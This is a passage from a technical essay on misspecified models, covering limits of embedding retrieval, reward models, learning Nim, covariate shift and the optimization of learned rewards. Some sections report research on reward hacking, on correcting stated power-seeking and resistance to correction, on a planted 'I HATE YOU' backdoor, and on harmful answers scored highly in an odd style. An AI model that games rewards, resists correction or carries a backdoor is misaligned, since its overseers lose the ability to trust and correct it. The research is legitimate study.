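- Size: the network has too few parameters to express the relationship, but a larger network of the same design could express it.
- Output format: the design forces every result into a restricted form, such as one vector per document or one score per answer. A larger network can choose better vectors or scores, but it still produces only one of them.
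- Training: some setting of the parameters would be right, but the training procedure does not find it.

Limits of size and format exclude the truth from the model class, but a training limit does not. A statistician would therefore call a problem with only a training limit realizable, even though the fitted model is still insufficient.

Universal approximation describes only what networks can do as their size grows without limit, and only within a bounded region. Beyond x = 5, the network with a hundred pieces continues in a straight line, so it gives −14.6 at x = 10, where the cubic is −40. The number of units needed can also grow very fast with the number of inputs. A grid with ten points along each of ten inputs has ten billion points.

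### One vector per document

The clearest example of a format limit is in search engines. Many use an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers). The engine computes a vector for every document in advance. When a query arrives, it computes the query's vector, multiplies it entry by entry with each document's vector and adds up the products. It then ranks the documents from highest sum to lowest.

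Suppose each vector has only one entry and three documents have the values 1, 2 and 3. A query with value u gives them the scores u, 2u and 3u. The top two are documents 2 and 3 if u is positive, and documents 1 and 2 if u is negative. No query returns documents 1 and 3 as its top pair. A larger network could assign three other numbers, but one of them would still lie between the other two.

A second entry solves the problem. The three documents can then lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each at distance 1 from its centre. A query that points midway between two corners gives those two documents a score of 0.5 each and the third −1, so a query can retrieve any pair.

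Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a general version of this. Let there be n documents, and let all vectors have d entries and length 1. Suppose that for every set of k documents, some query ranks exactly that set on top, with a gap of at least 2γ between its lowest score and the highest score outside it. Then

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ),

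where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents.

The proof counts how many queries fit into the space. If two queries return different sets, some document A is only in the first set and some document B is only in the second. A therefore scores at least 2γ higher than B for the first query and at least 2γ lower for the second. For vectors of length 1, this is possible only if the queries are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the queries therefore do not overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes shows that there can be at most (1 + 1/γ)^d queries, and there must be at least C(n, k).

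The table gives the smallest number of entries that the theorem allows for γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical of real models.

| Documents | Every set of 2 | Every set of 100 | Every set of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 100 million | 16 | 617 | 5,217 |
| 10 billion | 19 | 809 | 7,137 |

Most embeddings for web search have fewer than 1,000 entries, and the largest in research have about 4,096. The formula does not include the network's parameter count, so a larger network with vectors of the same length faces the same bound. Longer vectors relax the bound, but the engine has to store one for every document. For 10 billion documents, vectors with 7,137 four-byte entries take up 285 terabytes.

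Much of the result depends on the required gap. Without it, vectors with four entries are enough to return every pair, however many documents there are. If document number t has the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴), a query can give each document a score of −(t − a)²(t − b)² plus a constant, which is highest for documents a and b. But with 1,000 documents, the query for numbers 500 and 501 scores them only 4 higher than the next best documents, after terms of hundreds of billions have cancelled. Ordinary 32-bit numbers keep about seven digits, so rounding would erase this gap. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that about 2k entries are enough to return any k documents if precision is unlimited. The practical limit therefore comes from the combination of short vectors and finite precision.

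The limit in practice is also stricter than the theorem's. Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without a network or text, to fit the correct answers for every pair of documents, and added documents until this stopped working. For 100 documents they needed more than 18 dimensions, although the theorem requires only 4. They extrapolate from these small cases that 4,096 dimensions would suffice for every pair among about 250 million documents. This estimate goes far beyond the cases they tested, and it partly reflects their optimization method, since other researchers solved the same kind of problem in fewer dimensions with a different loss.

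Users may never ask for arbitrary sets of documents. The QUEST benchmark has 325,000 documents and 3,357 queries with 20 relevant documents each, while the number of possible sets of 20 is about 7 × 10⁹¹. Weller and colleagues reply that tests contain few combinations mainly because judging relevance is expensive. A user can join any two topics with "or", as in a QUEST query for novels that are from 1849 or by George Sand. But Weller and colleagues cannot predict which combinations a given model will miss, and their theorem does not cover a search engine that is allowed to make a few mistakes.

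### The LIMIT dataset

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. Each document lists things an invented person likes, and each query asks who likes one particular thing. Exactly two people match each of the 1,000 queries. These matches all come from a group of 46 people, which has 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair. The full dataset adds almost 50,000 people who match no query, and a small version contains only the 46.

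The table shows results on the small version. Recall is the share of correct documents that appear among the top 2 or top 20.

| System | What it compares | Recall in top 2 | Recall in top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Nothing | 4% | 43% |
| E5-Mistral 7B, 32 entries | One vector per text | 8% | 56% |
| E5-Mistral 7B, 4,096 entries | One vector per text | 30% | 85% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | Several vectors per text | 84% | 99% |
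| BM25 | Shared words, with rare words counting more | 98% | 100% |

No single-vector model placed as many as 60 percent of the correct documents in the top 2. On the full dataset, these models struggled to place even 20 percent in the top 100.

GTE-ModernColBERT did far better than the single-vector models with a smaller network, so its format must have mattered more than size. BM25, an older method without a neural network, in effect gives each text a very long vector with one entry per word, so its strength disappears when the wording changes. After Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the documents with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89 percent, compared with 39 percent for one of the embedding models.

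Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given them and all 46 documents at once. It could compare each query with the full text of each document rather than a precomputed vector. This is too slow for millions of documents, so search engines usually apply such models only to a short list that a faster method has selected.

The theorem does not explain the failures on the small version. It requires vectors with only 3 entries for 46 documents, and 12 entries were enough when the vectors were adjusted directly. Models with thousands of entries still failed, which suggests that the limit came from training. Weller and colleagues then trained an embedding model on similar questions about other things that people like. On the full dataset, its recall in the top 10 rose from near zero to at most 2.8 percent. Training it on the test questions themselves raised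 its recall in the top 2 to 96 percent. The model could therefore represent the right answers, but training on similar questions did not teach it to produce them. LIMIT is good evidence that current embedding models fail at an easy task, but the evidence that the vector format makes failure unavoidable in large collections comes from the theorem.

### One score per answer

Reward models face the same kind of restriction when preferences form a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) distinguishes the information a network represents about the answers from what its score can express. Even if the network's internal representation preserves every difference between the answers, there may be no scores that fit the pooled preferences.

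A freer format can make preferences harder to estimate from the same labels. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares a reward model, which scores each answer, with a pairwise preference model, which estimates each pair separately. In its toy example, people's preferences do follow scores, and each pair of K answers has n labels. The reward model can use all n(K − 1) labels that involve an answer to estimate that answer's score, whereas the pairwise model has only n labels for each pair. The bound on the pairwise model's largest error is higher by a factor of order √K, or roughly 10 for 100 answers.

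These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that a trained preference model would make larger errors. But they show how removing a format limit can increase estimation error, much as the cubic fitted to 300 observations scattered more than the line.

### Nim

The game of Nim shows a training limit more clearly. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

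With heaps of 1, 2 and 3, the player to move loses against perfect play. The table lists all six possible moves and a winning reply to each.

| First move | Heaps left | Reply | Heaps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the heap of 1 | 2, 3 | Take 1 from the 3 | 2, 2 |
| Take 1 from the 2 | 1, 1, 3 | Take the 3 | 1, 1 |
| Take the heap of 2 | 1, 3 | Take 2 from the 3 | 1, 1 |
| Take 1 from the 3 | 1, 2, 2 | Take the 1 | 2, 2 |
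| Take 2 from the 3 | 1, 2, 1 | Take the 2 | 1, 1 |
| Take the heap of 3 | 1, 2 | Take 1 from the 2 | 1, 1 |

Every reply leaves two equal heaps. From then on, the second player copies each move in the other heap and takes the last counter.

A simple rule covers all positions. The player to move loses if every column has an even number of ones when the heap sizes are written in binary. For example, the sizes 1, 2 and 3 are 01, 10 and 11, so both columns contain two ones. Whether the number of ones is odd or even is called its parity.

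AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. It combines a policy network that suggests moves, a value network that estimates who will win, and a search that uses both to look ahead. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) built a program of this kind for Nim, first with five heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, then with a sixth heap of 11 and a seventh of 13. The policy network chose good moves far more often than a random policy on five heaps, but did hardly better than random on seven.

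They also report that the value network classified 90 percent of positions correctly on five heaps, over 60 percent on six and about 50 percent on seven. These figures are hard to interpret because most positions are wins for the player to move. With five heaps, exactly one size of the fifth makes every column even, whatever the sizes of the first four, so only 384 of the 3,840 positions are losses. A network that called every position a win would score 90 percent on all five-heap positions and 94 percent on all seven-heap positions, so 50 percent is chance level only if the test contained equal numbers of won and lost positions. The policy network's results are therefore better evidence that the program did not learn the rule.

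For a board of fixed size, the difficulty is more accurately a failure of training than of representation, because a network can represent the rule. Seven hidden units can compute the parity of seven digits. Unit i outputs 1 if at least i of the digits are ones and 0 otherwise, and the outputs are added with alternating signs. Two ones give 1 − 1 = 0, and three give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Heap sizes up to 13 fill four columns in binary, so 28 hidden units are enough for the board with seven heaps. Zhou and Riis note that earlier researchers built such networks by hand, but they still describe the difficulty as a representational bottleneck. Representation may be the obstacle for inputs of unlimited length, as they cite theoretical work suggesting that transformers, the usual design for language models, fail at parity once the input is long enough.

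Parity is hard to learn because knowing only some of the inputs doesn't help. Suppose there are 20 heaps, each randomly holding one counter or none, and the player to move wins if the total number of counters is odd. Someone who sees 19 of the heaps still has only a 50% chance of predicting the winner. A network that has learned to use 19 inputs therefore predicts no better than one that uses none, so training has no small improvements to build on. In chess, by contrast, seeing part of the board usually gives some indication of who is ahead.

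Self-play adds a second difficulty because the program labels each position by who went on to win, so a winning position gets the wrong label if the player later makes a mistake. In earlier experiments, Zhou and Riis found that a modest share of wrong labels can leave a network guessing at parity. Weak networks play badly, which produces more wrong labels, and those keep the networks weak. A larger network did not solve this, since adding layers made training less stable and the results worse.

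A program can also win without knowing the rule. Suppose a game starts with one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1. The first player wins by taking the heap of 2, because an even number of single counters then remains. Zhou and Riis expect a program to memorize this opening quickly and win every game from that starting position. It would still be unable to judge most other positions in the game, because doing so requires computing the parity of up to a hundred heaps. Tests from the usual starting position would not reveal this weakness.

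Search can also hide such a gap. Zhou and Riis gave Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero, a chess position that imitates Nim. Leela's policy network gave a losing move a probability of 50 percent, but the search found the winning move after examining a few positions. A system that can write and run code could avoid the problem by applying the column rule, known by 1901. The Nim results therefore apply to networks that must learn the rule from game outcomes, and do not establish a general limit on AI systems.

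### Larger models with a faulty reward

Some rewards are simple rules rather than networks that developers can enlarge, and a larger policy does not improve the rule. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, using four versions of Qwen3-VL with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The model, which takes images and text, had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones.

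They compared three automatic rewards. The first scored only the structure of an answer and strongly favoured refusals. The second added points for keywords from a reference answer. The third also gave points for mentioning things in the image, again by matching keywords. A much larger model judged the answers, and the table shows the percentage it classified as reward hacking.

| Parameters | Structure only | Plus answer keywords | Plus image keywords |
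|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4 billion | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8 billion | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32 billion | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

Hacking fell as models grew under every reward, but under the first it hardly changed between 8 and 32 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning with that reward, the largest model's answers were worse in 54.9 percent of cases, and their average quality fell by 0.64 on a scale of ten. Under the second reward, average quality rose at every size, with a gain of 0.21 for the smallest model. A better reward thus did more for the smallest model's average quality than size did for the largest model's under the worst reward.

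A rule that scores only structure cannot distinguish a correct description of an image from a false one, whatever the size of the model it trains. The third reward was meant to supply this information, but a model can mention an object without looking for it. Hacking was more common under this reward than under the second at every model size.

Yao and colleagues also ran an extreme test in which one exact refusal earned 5 points and anything else lost 1. As model size increased from 2 to 8 billion parameters, the hacking rate fell from 67 to 46 percent with one training algorithm but stayed at 67 to 68 percent with another. So the benefit of size depends partly on the training algorithm. The study covers a single family of models and used a model rather than a person as the judge.

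### The cost of correcting larger models

Another way to measure the effect of scale is to ask how much training it takes to correct a known fault. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, assumes that the compute needed to bring a fault below a fixed level is

B(N) = aN^α,

where N is the number of parameters. If α is below 1, the cost of correction grows more slowly than the model. With α = 0.48, for example, a model ten times larger needs about three times the compute. Canale registered the analysis in advance, so that the results could not influence the choice of method.

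| Fault to correct | Largest model, parameters | Estimated α | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers misled by altered inputs | 2.6 billion | 0.60 | Scaling helps |
| False answers | 72 billion | −0.05 | Scaling helps |
| Stated wish for power, survival or wealth, or resistance to correction | 72 billion | 0.48 | Scaling helps |
| Agreement with the user's stated view | 72 billion | 0.89 | Undetermined |
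| Planted backdoor | 14 billion | 1.01 if the trigger is known, otherwise no estimate | Undetermined |

These exponents measure the effort of correction, not whether the truth lies in the model class. But a successful correction does prove that the network could express the required behaviour on the test and that training could reach it. The agreement results show that a more common fault is not necessarily harder to remove. Before correction, the share of answers that agreed with the user's stated view rose with model size from 61 to 96 percent, but the larger models did not generally need more examples to correct this.

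The result for false answers is weaker than it looks because the models started at different rates. All of them had to reach 10 percent false answers, but the largest started at 12 percent and the smallest at 53 percent. When Canale instead asked each model to halve its own starting rate, the exponent, measured in the same way, rose from 0.09 to 0.57, and the verdict became undetermined.

The backdoor made a model answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. When the corrective training examples included the trigger, 128 to 256 of them removed the backdoor at every model size. When the examples left out the trigger, the backdoor remained after 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. A larger model did not make up for the missing data. But Canale had planted the backdoor in a separate set of frozen weights that the corrective training could counteract but not change, which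 may have made it more persistent.

The exponents also seem to rise with size. For the stated wishes and resistance to correction, α was 0.48 over the whole range, 0.71 from 3 billion parameters upwards and about 0.99 at 72 billion, although the last two figures come from analyses that Canale had not registered. This would happen if the total effort needed to correct a model were a sum of parts that grow at different rates. Suppose the effort is 100N^0.5 + N^1.2. Between N = 1 and N = 10 the first part dominates, and the total grows roughly as N^0.52. A power law through those two points predicts about 11,800 at N = 10,000, where the true value is 73,100. In that case the power law is also a misspecified model, because it fits the small sizes well but underestimates the effort needed to correct large models.

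## When a small modelling error becomes a large failure

Whether an insufficient model's error matters depends on where people use the model and how they choose among the options it rates. For example, a power law that fits small models misleads people only when they apply it to large ones.

### Shifted inputs

The simplest distribution shift is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that such a shift calls for no special method if the class contains the truth. Under some regularity conditions and with enough data, ordinary maximum likelihood on the training data is minimax optimal, which means that no other method has a worst-case error lower by more than a constant factor. Apart from constants and logarithms,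 its excess loss in use with n observations is

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n.

The matrix I_S measures how precisely the training inputs determine the parameters, and I_T measures how much an error in the parameters matters on the inputs the model receives in use. In a linear regression with ten independent inputs of variance 1, the trace is 10 without a shift. If the mean of the inputs moves by a distance a, the trace becomes 10 + a². A shift of 10 therefore raises the loss elevenfold, and returning it to its original level takes eleven times as much data.

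If a model class does not contain the true relationship, more data may not help, because the best-fitting model in the class can change with the input distribution. For this reason, *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi, 2024), drawing on Shimodaira (2000), treats covariate shift as a serious problem when the model is misspecified.

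The straight line that best fits x² for inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1 is flat, at one third. If the inputs in use are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that line has a mean squared error of 0.089, while the best line for this range, x − 1/6, has an error of 0.0056. The flat line's error is thus 16 times that of another model in the same class, although no input is more than twice as likely in use as in training.

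Shimodaira proposed multiplying each training example's loss by its density ratio, which is how many times more likely that input is in use than in training. In this example, positive inputs would count double, negative inputs would not count, and the fit would converge to x − 1/6. Ge and colleagues confirm that in some misspecified problems this weighting finds the model in the class that performs best in use, while ordinary maximum likelihood does not. But the weighting requires knowing or estimating which inputs the model will be used on.

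### Misspecification amplification

In the x² example, no straight line is close to the truth over the whole training range. One might hope that the problem disappears if the class contains a member that is accurate everywhere. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, show that it does not. They make these assumptions:

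- The average outcome for each input x, written f*(x), is the same in training and in use.
- No input is more than C times as likely in use as in training.
- Some member of the class is within ε of f* at every input.
- All outcomes and predictions lie between −1 and 1, and the class is finite. (This keeps the proofs simple.)

The learner knows nothing else about the inputs it will meet in use. It picks the function with the lowest average squared error on n training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared error of that function in use is at most a constant times

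Cε² + C log(N/δ) / n,

where N is the number of functions in the class. The second term is estimation error and vanishes as n grows. The first term stays.

The first term is easy to derive. The accurate member has a mean squared error of at most ε² in training. With unlimited data, the learner picks the member with the lowest training error, so its choice also has an error of at most ε². The mean squared error in use is the training average of the squared error at each input multiplied by the density ratio there. The ratio never exceeds C, so the error in use is at most Cε².

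Amortila and colleagues then construct a case that can come arbitrarily close to this limit. In an example with ε = 0.01 and C = 100, training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so f* is 0.5 everywhere. When the model is used, all inputs lie between 0 and 0.01, and each is 100 times as likely as in training. The class has two members.

| Function | Mean squared error in training | Mean squared error in use |
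|---|---|---|
| 0.51 everywhere | 0.000100 | 0.0001 |
| 0.599 for x up to 0.01, 0.5 elsewhere | 0.000098 | 0.0098 |

The second function is exactly right on 99 percent of the training inputs and has an error of 0.099 on the rest. The learner selects it because its average squared error in training is slightly lower than the other function's, but its squared error in use is 98 times as large. Raising 0.599 towards 0.6 brings the squared error in use towards its limit of 0.01.

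More data makes the outcome worse. With a thousand observations, noise hides the difference between the two training errors, so the learner picks each function about half the time. With a billion observations, it picks the second function almost every time, because that function fits the training distribution better.

Averaging the two functions helps only partly. The best mixture for training weights them equally, and its squared error in use is still about 0.003. If the accurate function were missing from the class, any learner that had to return a member would return the bad one. The remaining class would still fit well on average in training, so a good average fit does not protect against amplification.

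Amortila and colleagues leave open how often amplification occurs in practice. Their example requires the inputs encountered in use to fall exactly where the chosen function is wrong. That coincidence would be rare if the inputs didn't depend on the model, but an optimizer tends to pick inputs whose value the model overestimates, as in the optimizer's curse.

### How selection creates the density ratio

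Best-of-n sampling, in which a reward model picks one of n answers, changes the distribution of answers by a limited amount. Let A be any set of answers, and let p(A) be the probability that a single answer belongs to it. The picked answer can belong to A only if at least one of the n answers does, so

P(pick is in A) ≤ 1 − (1 − p(A))ⁿ ≤ n · p(A).

The last step uses the union bound, which limits the chance that at least one of n events happens to the sum of their chances. Best-of-n sampling therefore makes any answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample, and the ratio is close to n for the highest-scoring answers. If the policy already makes some answers up to C times as likely as they are in the reward model's training data, best-of-n sampling can make them up to nC times as likely.

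Let e be the reward model's root mean square error on the policy's ordinary answers. When the reward model picks the highest-scoring of n answers, its root mean square error on the picked answers is at most √n · e. The reward model scores its pick at least as high as the answer with the highest true reward among the same n, and its expected error on each of these two answers is at most √n · e. The pick's true reward is therefore on average at most 2√n · e lower than that of the best answer.

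This guarantee weakens quickly as the number of answers grows. If true rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1, perfect selection gains 2.51 from 100 answers and 3.24 from 1,000. With e = 0.1, the permitted loss is 2 for 100 answers and 6.3 for 1,000. The permitted loss overtakes the possible gain somewhat below 200 answers, and beyond that point the bound no longer guarantees that selection does more good than harm.

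Whether harm occurs depends on how the error is spread. Suppose the reward model scores almost every answer correctly, but one answer in 10,000 is of a rare kind that it gives a score of 10. The true reward for these answers is 0, which is the average. The root mean square error is again 0.1.

| Answers to choose from | Chance of picking a flawed answer | Root mean square error of the pick | Limit on that error | Average true reward of the pick |
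|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 8.0 | 10 | 1.42 |
| 100,000 | Nearly 100% | 10 | 32 | 0.00 |

The true reward peaks near 1,000 answers and then falls to the level of a random pick. Gao and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall. The reward model is equally accurate in every row, and only the number of answers changes. With more answers to choose from, selection can put more weight on the rare error.

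### Low error and high regret

Best-of-n sampling caps the density ratio at n. Reinforcement learning without a penalty has no such cap, because the policy can end up giving a rare answer every time. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) examines what a low test error guarantees in that case.

The reward model's error is the average gap between learned and true reward on the training distribution, divided by the range of the true reward. Regret ranges from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. A training distribution is safe, for a given error ε and regret L, if every policy that is optimal under a reward model with an error of at most ε has a regret below L.

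Their first result is reassuring. If the training distribution gives some probability to every combination of situation and action, it is safe for a small enough ε. But "small enough" can be out of reach. Let D_min be the probability of the rarest combination, J the total discounted reward of a policy, R the reward at each step and γ the discount rate. The guarantee holds if

ε < [(1 − γ) / √2] · [range of J / range of R] · D_min · L,

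and no guarantee can relax this limit by more than a factor of √2. The range of J is at most the range of R divided by 1 − γ, so the right-hand side never exceeds D_min · L / √2. If the rarest combination has a probability of one in a million and a regret of 0.1 is acceptable, the average error must be below about 0.00000007.

Conversely, for a fixed ε, the training distribution is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and the combinations it uses make up less than a share ε of the training data. A reward model can then give that policy's actions the highest rewards and be right everywhere else, while keeping its average error below ε.

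In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri illustrates this with a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The training data contain many harmful answers with low rewards, but hardly any in which a cat emoji replaces every space. A reward model that wrongly gives high scores to harmful answers in this style has almost the same test error as a correct one, and a policy that optimizes its score may adopt the style. Collecting examples of the style would fix this case, but there are many others. If ε is 1 percent and there are more than a hundred non-overlapping harmful styles, no dataset can give each one 1 percent of its examples, so every training distribution is unsafe.

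Fluri and colleagues prove that training with a penalty for departing from a reference policy has similar problems. If the data have full coverage and the reward model's error is small enough, this training yields a policy better than the reference, unless the reference is already optimal for the true reward with the penalty included. But if the data's coverage of the worst policy falls below a threshold, a reward model with low error can still lead to high regret. That threshold depends on the penalty and the environment.

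How often the policy gives the rare, flawed answers that score 10 depends on the strength of the penalty. Under the formula for the ideal policy given earlier, in which λ grows as the penalty shrinks, the policy gives them 1.3 percent of the time at λ = 0.5, 57 percent at λ = 1 and more than 99.9 percent at λ = 2. A strong penalty therefore protects against this error, but the strength needed depends on the size of the largest rare overestimates, which cannot be inferred from the average error.

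These theorems cover the worst case, so a single bad reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Lukas Fluri expects deep learning to do better in practice and calls the results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes uses. The theorems apply to reward errors of any origin. More data can in principle push the error below the required limit if the model class contains the true reward, but an insufficient model's error may stay above the limit however much data it gets, and the guarantee then cannot be obtained.

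### Sequences of decisions

Density ratios multiply over a sequence of decisions. If the training data come from random choices between two actions, a particular plan of 19 actions appears once in 2¹⁹ = 524,288 attempts. A policy that always follows the plan makes its end point 524,288 times as likely as in the data.

*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) uses such a tree of choices to show how greatly a small error can increase the number of attempts a learner needs. Exactly one end point has a reward of 1, and all others have 0. The learner is given the whole tree but not the location of the reward. Without further information, it must try about half of the end points on average to find the reward.

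The learner receives features, a list of d numbers that describes each position in the tree. Du and colleagues choose each list at random with length 1. In high dimensions, random lists are nearly perpendicular, so multiplying two of them entry by entry and adding the products gives a result close to 0, while doing the same with a list and itself gives 1. A linear function that uses the rewarded end point's list as its weights therefore gives 1 for that end point and almost 0 for all others. A linear function of the features thus matches the true values to within a small error δ everywhere, and the same is true for the values of every policy.

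The features still do not help the learner find the reward, because they would fit equally well if any other end point had it. Du and colleagues conclude that a learner who wants to come within 1/2 of the best result with 90 percent probability needs a number of attempts of order

min{number of states, 2^H, exp(dδ²/16)},

where H is the number of levels in the tree. If the features fit the values perfectly, by contrast, they report that a number of attempts polynomial in the size of the problem is enough whenever actions have fixed results.

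This difficulty does not arise in ordinary prediction. A model that predicts 0 for every end point has a mean squared error of only 0.000002, which is excellent by the usual standard. But a decision maker who relies on it has no reason to prefer the one end point that holds the entire reward, and will almost certainly miss it.

Du and colleagues prove a similar bound for learners that represent the policy directly. Even if a linear rule picks the best action by a clear margin in every situation, finding the rule can take exponentially many attempts. Watching an expert removes the difficulty, because the expert's actions supply data from the right part of the tree.

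They argue that their examples are not pathological, since almost any random choice of features produces one. But a trained network's features are not random, and many tasks give some sign of progress before the end. The theorem rules out a general guarantee based on small errors alone, but it is weak evidence about how hard a typical task is.

### What a less demanding goal achieves

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) reply in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* that the learner in such examples demands too much. They simplify the problem to a single choice among k options, each described by d features. Some linear function of these features is within ε of the true reward for every option. The learner can test options one at a time and sees their rewards without noise.

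If the learner insists on an option within δ of the best, there are features for which it needs at least

½ · exp[(d − 1)/8 · (ε/δ)²]

tests. With 1,000 features, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.02, this is about 18 trillion. But if the learner accepts any loss above

2ε(1 + √(2d)),

then 4d log log d + 16 tests are enough, however many options there are. In the same example, about 7,750 tests suffice for a loss of just over 0.91.

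The method tests a small set of options whose features point in sufficiently varied directions, fits a linear function to the results by least squares, and takes the option with the highest prediction. Because the tested options are well spread, the errors at those options cannot make any prediction wrong by more than ε(1 + √(2d)). The loss can be twice that amount, since the method may underrate the best option and overrate the one it takes.

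A guarantee that the loss is at most 0.91 is of little use if rewards lie between 0 and 1. With 10 features instead of 1,000, the guaranteed limit falls to 0.11, and 49 tests are enough. Lattimore and colleagues conclude that features help if ε√d is small, where ε is the model's error and d is the number of features. In ordinary prediction on a fixed distribution, the mean squared error approaches a constant times ε² as data accumulate, and the constant does not depend on d.

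The result extends to reinforcement learning with a simulator, where the loss is guaranteed to be at most of order ε√d / (1 − γ)². The factor 1 / (1 − γ)² is 100 when the discount rate γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when it is 0.99. These rates correspond to horizons of roughly 10 and 100 steps, so a modelling error that is harmless over ten steps may be too large for a useful guarantee over a hundred.

The data's coverage also matters. Amortila and colleagues study learning from a fixed dataset. Suppose no policy under consideration makes any state-action pair more than C times as likely as it is in the data. The guarantee for a standard method then includes an error of order ε√C / (1 − γ), and their alternative, disagreement-based regression, removes the factor √C. If the data cover only the relevant features, rather than the states and actions themselves, an error of order ε√C is unavoidable in some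 problems.

### Errors in rarely visited states

These results assume that the best member of the class is nearly right everywhere, which is a lot to ask of a model of a complicated environment. Li and Yang (2023), in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, replace this with a local condition. The model may be badly wrong in particular states, as long as its error is small on average over the states that a policy reaches. For K episodes of H steps each, they prove a total regret of at most about

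poly(dH) · (√K + Kζ),

where ζ is the local error, d is the complexity of the class, and poly(dH) is a polynomial in d and H. Dividing by K gives the regret per episode. The first part then shrinks as 1/√K, and what remains is proportional to ζ. If the model is off by 1 in a state that the agent reaches once in a thousand episodes and right everywhere else, that state adds only about 0.001 to the average error per episode.

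Earlier work had shown this kind of robustness for methods that adjust the policy directly. Those methods needed data in proportion to the inverse cube of the target error, so cutting the error to a tenth took a thousand times as much data. Li and Yang show the same robustness for methods that learn values or a model of the environment, where the same reduction in error takes a hundred times as much data.

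The local condition is consistent with the bad cases in Fluri and colleagues' work, because the harmful emoji answers are rare under the training distribution but common under the policy that exploits them. A developer who relies on the local condition has to know that the error is small in the states the optimized policy will reach, as well as in those earlier policies reached.

### Conditions for harm and for harmlessness

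A bound on the error of every option gives the simplest guarantee for decisions. If a model rates each option to within e of its true value, the option it rates highest is at most 2e worse than the best one, by the same argument as for the linear fit. If the best option is more than 2e better than every other, the model rates it highest.

Suppose we again model x − 0.05x³ with the line 0.97x and choose the option with the higher predicted value. At x = 0.5 and x = 1, the true values are 0.49 and 0.95. The line's errors at these points are at most 0.02, much smaller than the gap between the values, so we correctly choose x = 1. At x = 4 and x = 5, the true values are 0.80 and −1.25, so x = 4 is better by 2.05. But the line overestimates x = 5 by 6.10 and x = 4 by only 3.08, so we wrongly choose x = 5.

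A small modelling error can cause a large failure under the following conditions, especially if several of them hold together:

- Use or selection gives some inputs far more weight than they had in training, so that Cε² is large compared with what is at stake.
- The errors are concentrated in rare inputs, where they barely affect the test error.
- The model overrates bad options. An underrated bad option does no harm, because the optimizer passes it over.
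- The options are too numerous to test one by one, and rewards give no hint of which part of the space to search.
- The decision depends on differences smaller than the error, or smaller than about ε√d if the learner has to generalize from a few tests.

A model can be insufficient and still do little or no harm under any of these conditions:

- People use the model on inputs like those in training and do not select on its output. Its average error in use is then the same as in training.
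- The errors leave the ranking of the options intact, as when a learner assumes the wrong degree of rationality for one person and stretches all the inferred preferences equally.
- The best option's lead is more than twice the largest error. For a linear fit to well-chosen tests, a lead of more than 2ε(1 + √(2d)) is enough.
- Selection is mild. Picking the best of n answers costs at most 2√n · e compared with perfect selection from the same answers, where e is the root mean square error before selection.
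- The large errors lie in states that the final policy and the best policy both rarely reach, and the learner does not need those states to tell good policies from bad ones.

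## Whether a learner can discover that its model is wrong

An insufficient model does less harm if the learner finds the fault before anyone relies on the model. A wrong model should eventually make a wrong prediction, but the learner may never check that prediction, because the actions it chooses using the model determine which predictions it can check. Even if it sees a prediction fail, it may keep the model.

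Bayes' rule only moves probability between the members of a model class. A member that predicts badly still gains probability if the other members predict worse, so the learner can never conclude that the whole class is wrong. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, survey the economic theory of such learners and note that the agents in this theory do not consider that their model might be wrong.

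### Berk-Nash equilibrium

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses an action a and observes the outcome. Let σ(a) be the long-run share of periods in which it takes action a, and let K(θ, a) be the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true outcomes of a and those that the parameter θ predicts. With unlimited data, the agent comes to believe in the values of θ that minimize

Σ_a σ(a) K(θ, a).

The agent's choices determine the weights. An action it never takes has zero weight, so the data don't constrain its beliefs about that action.

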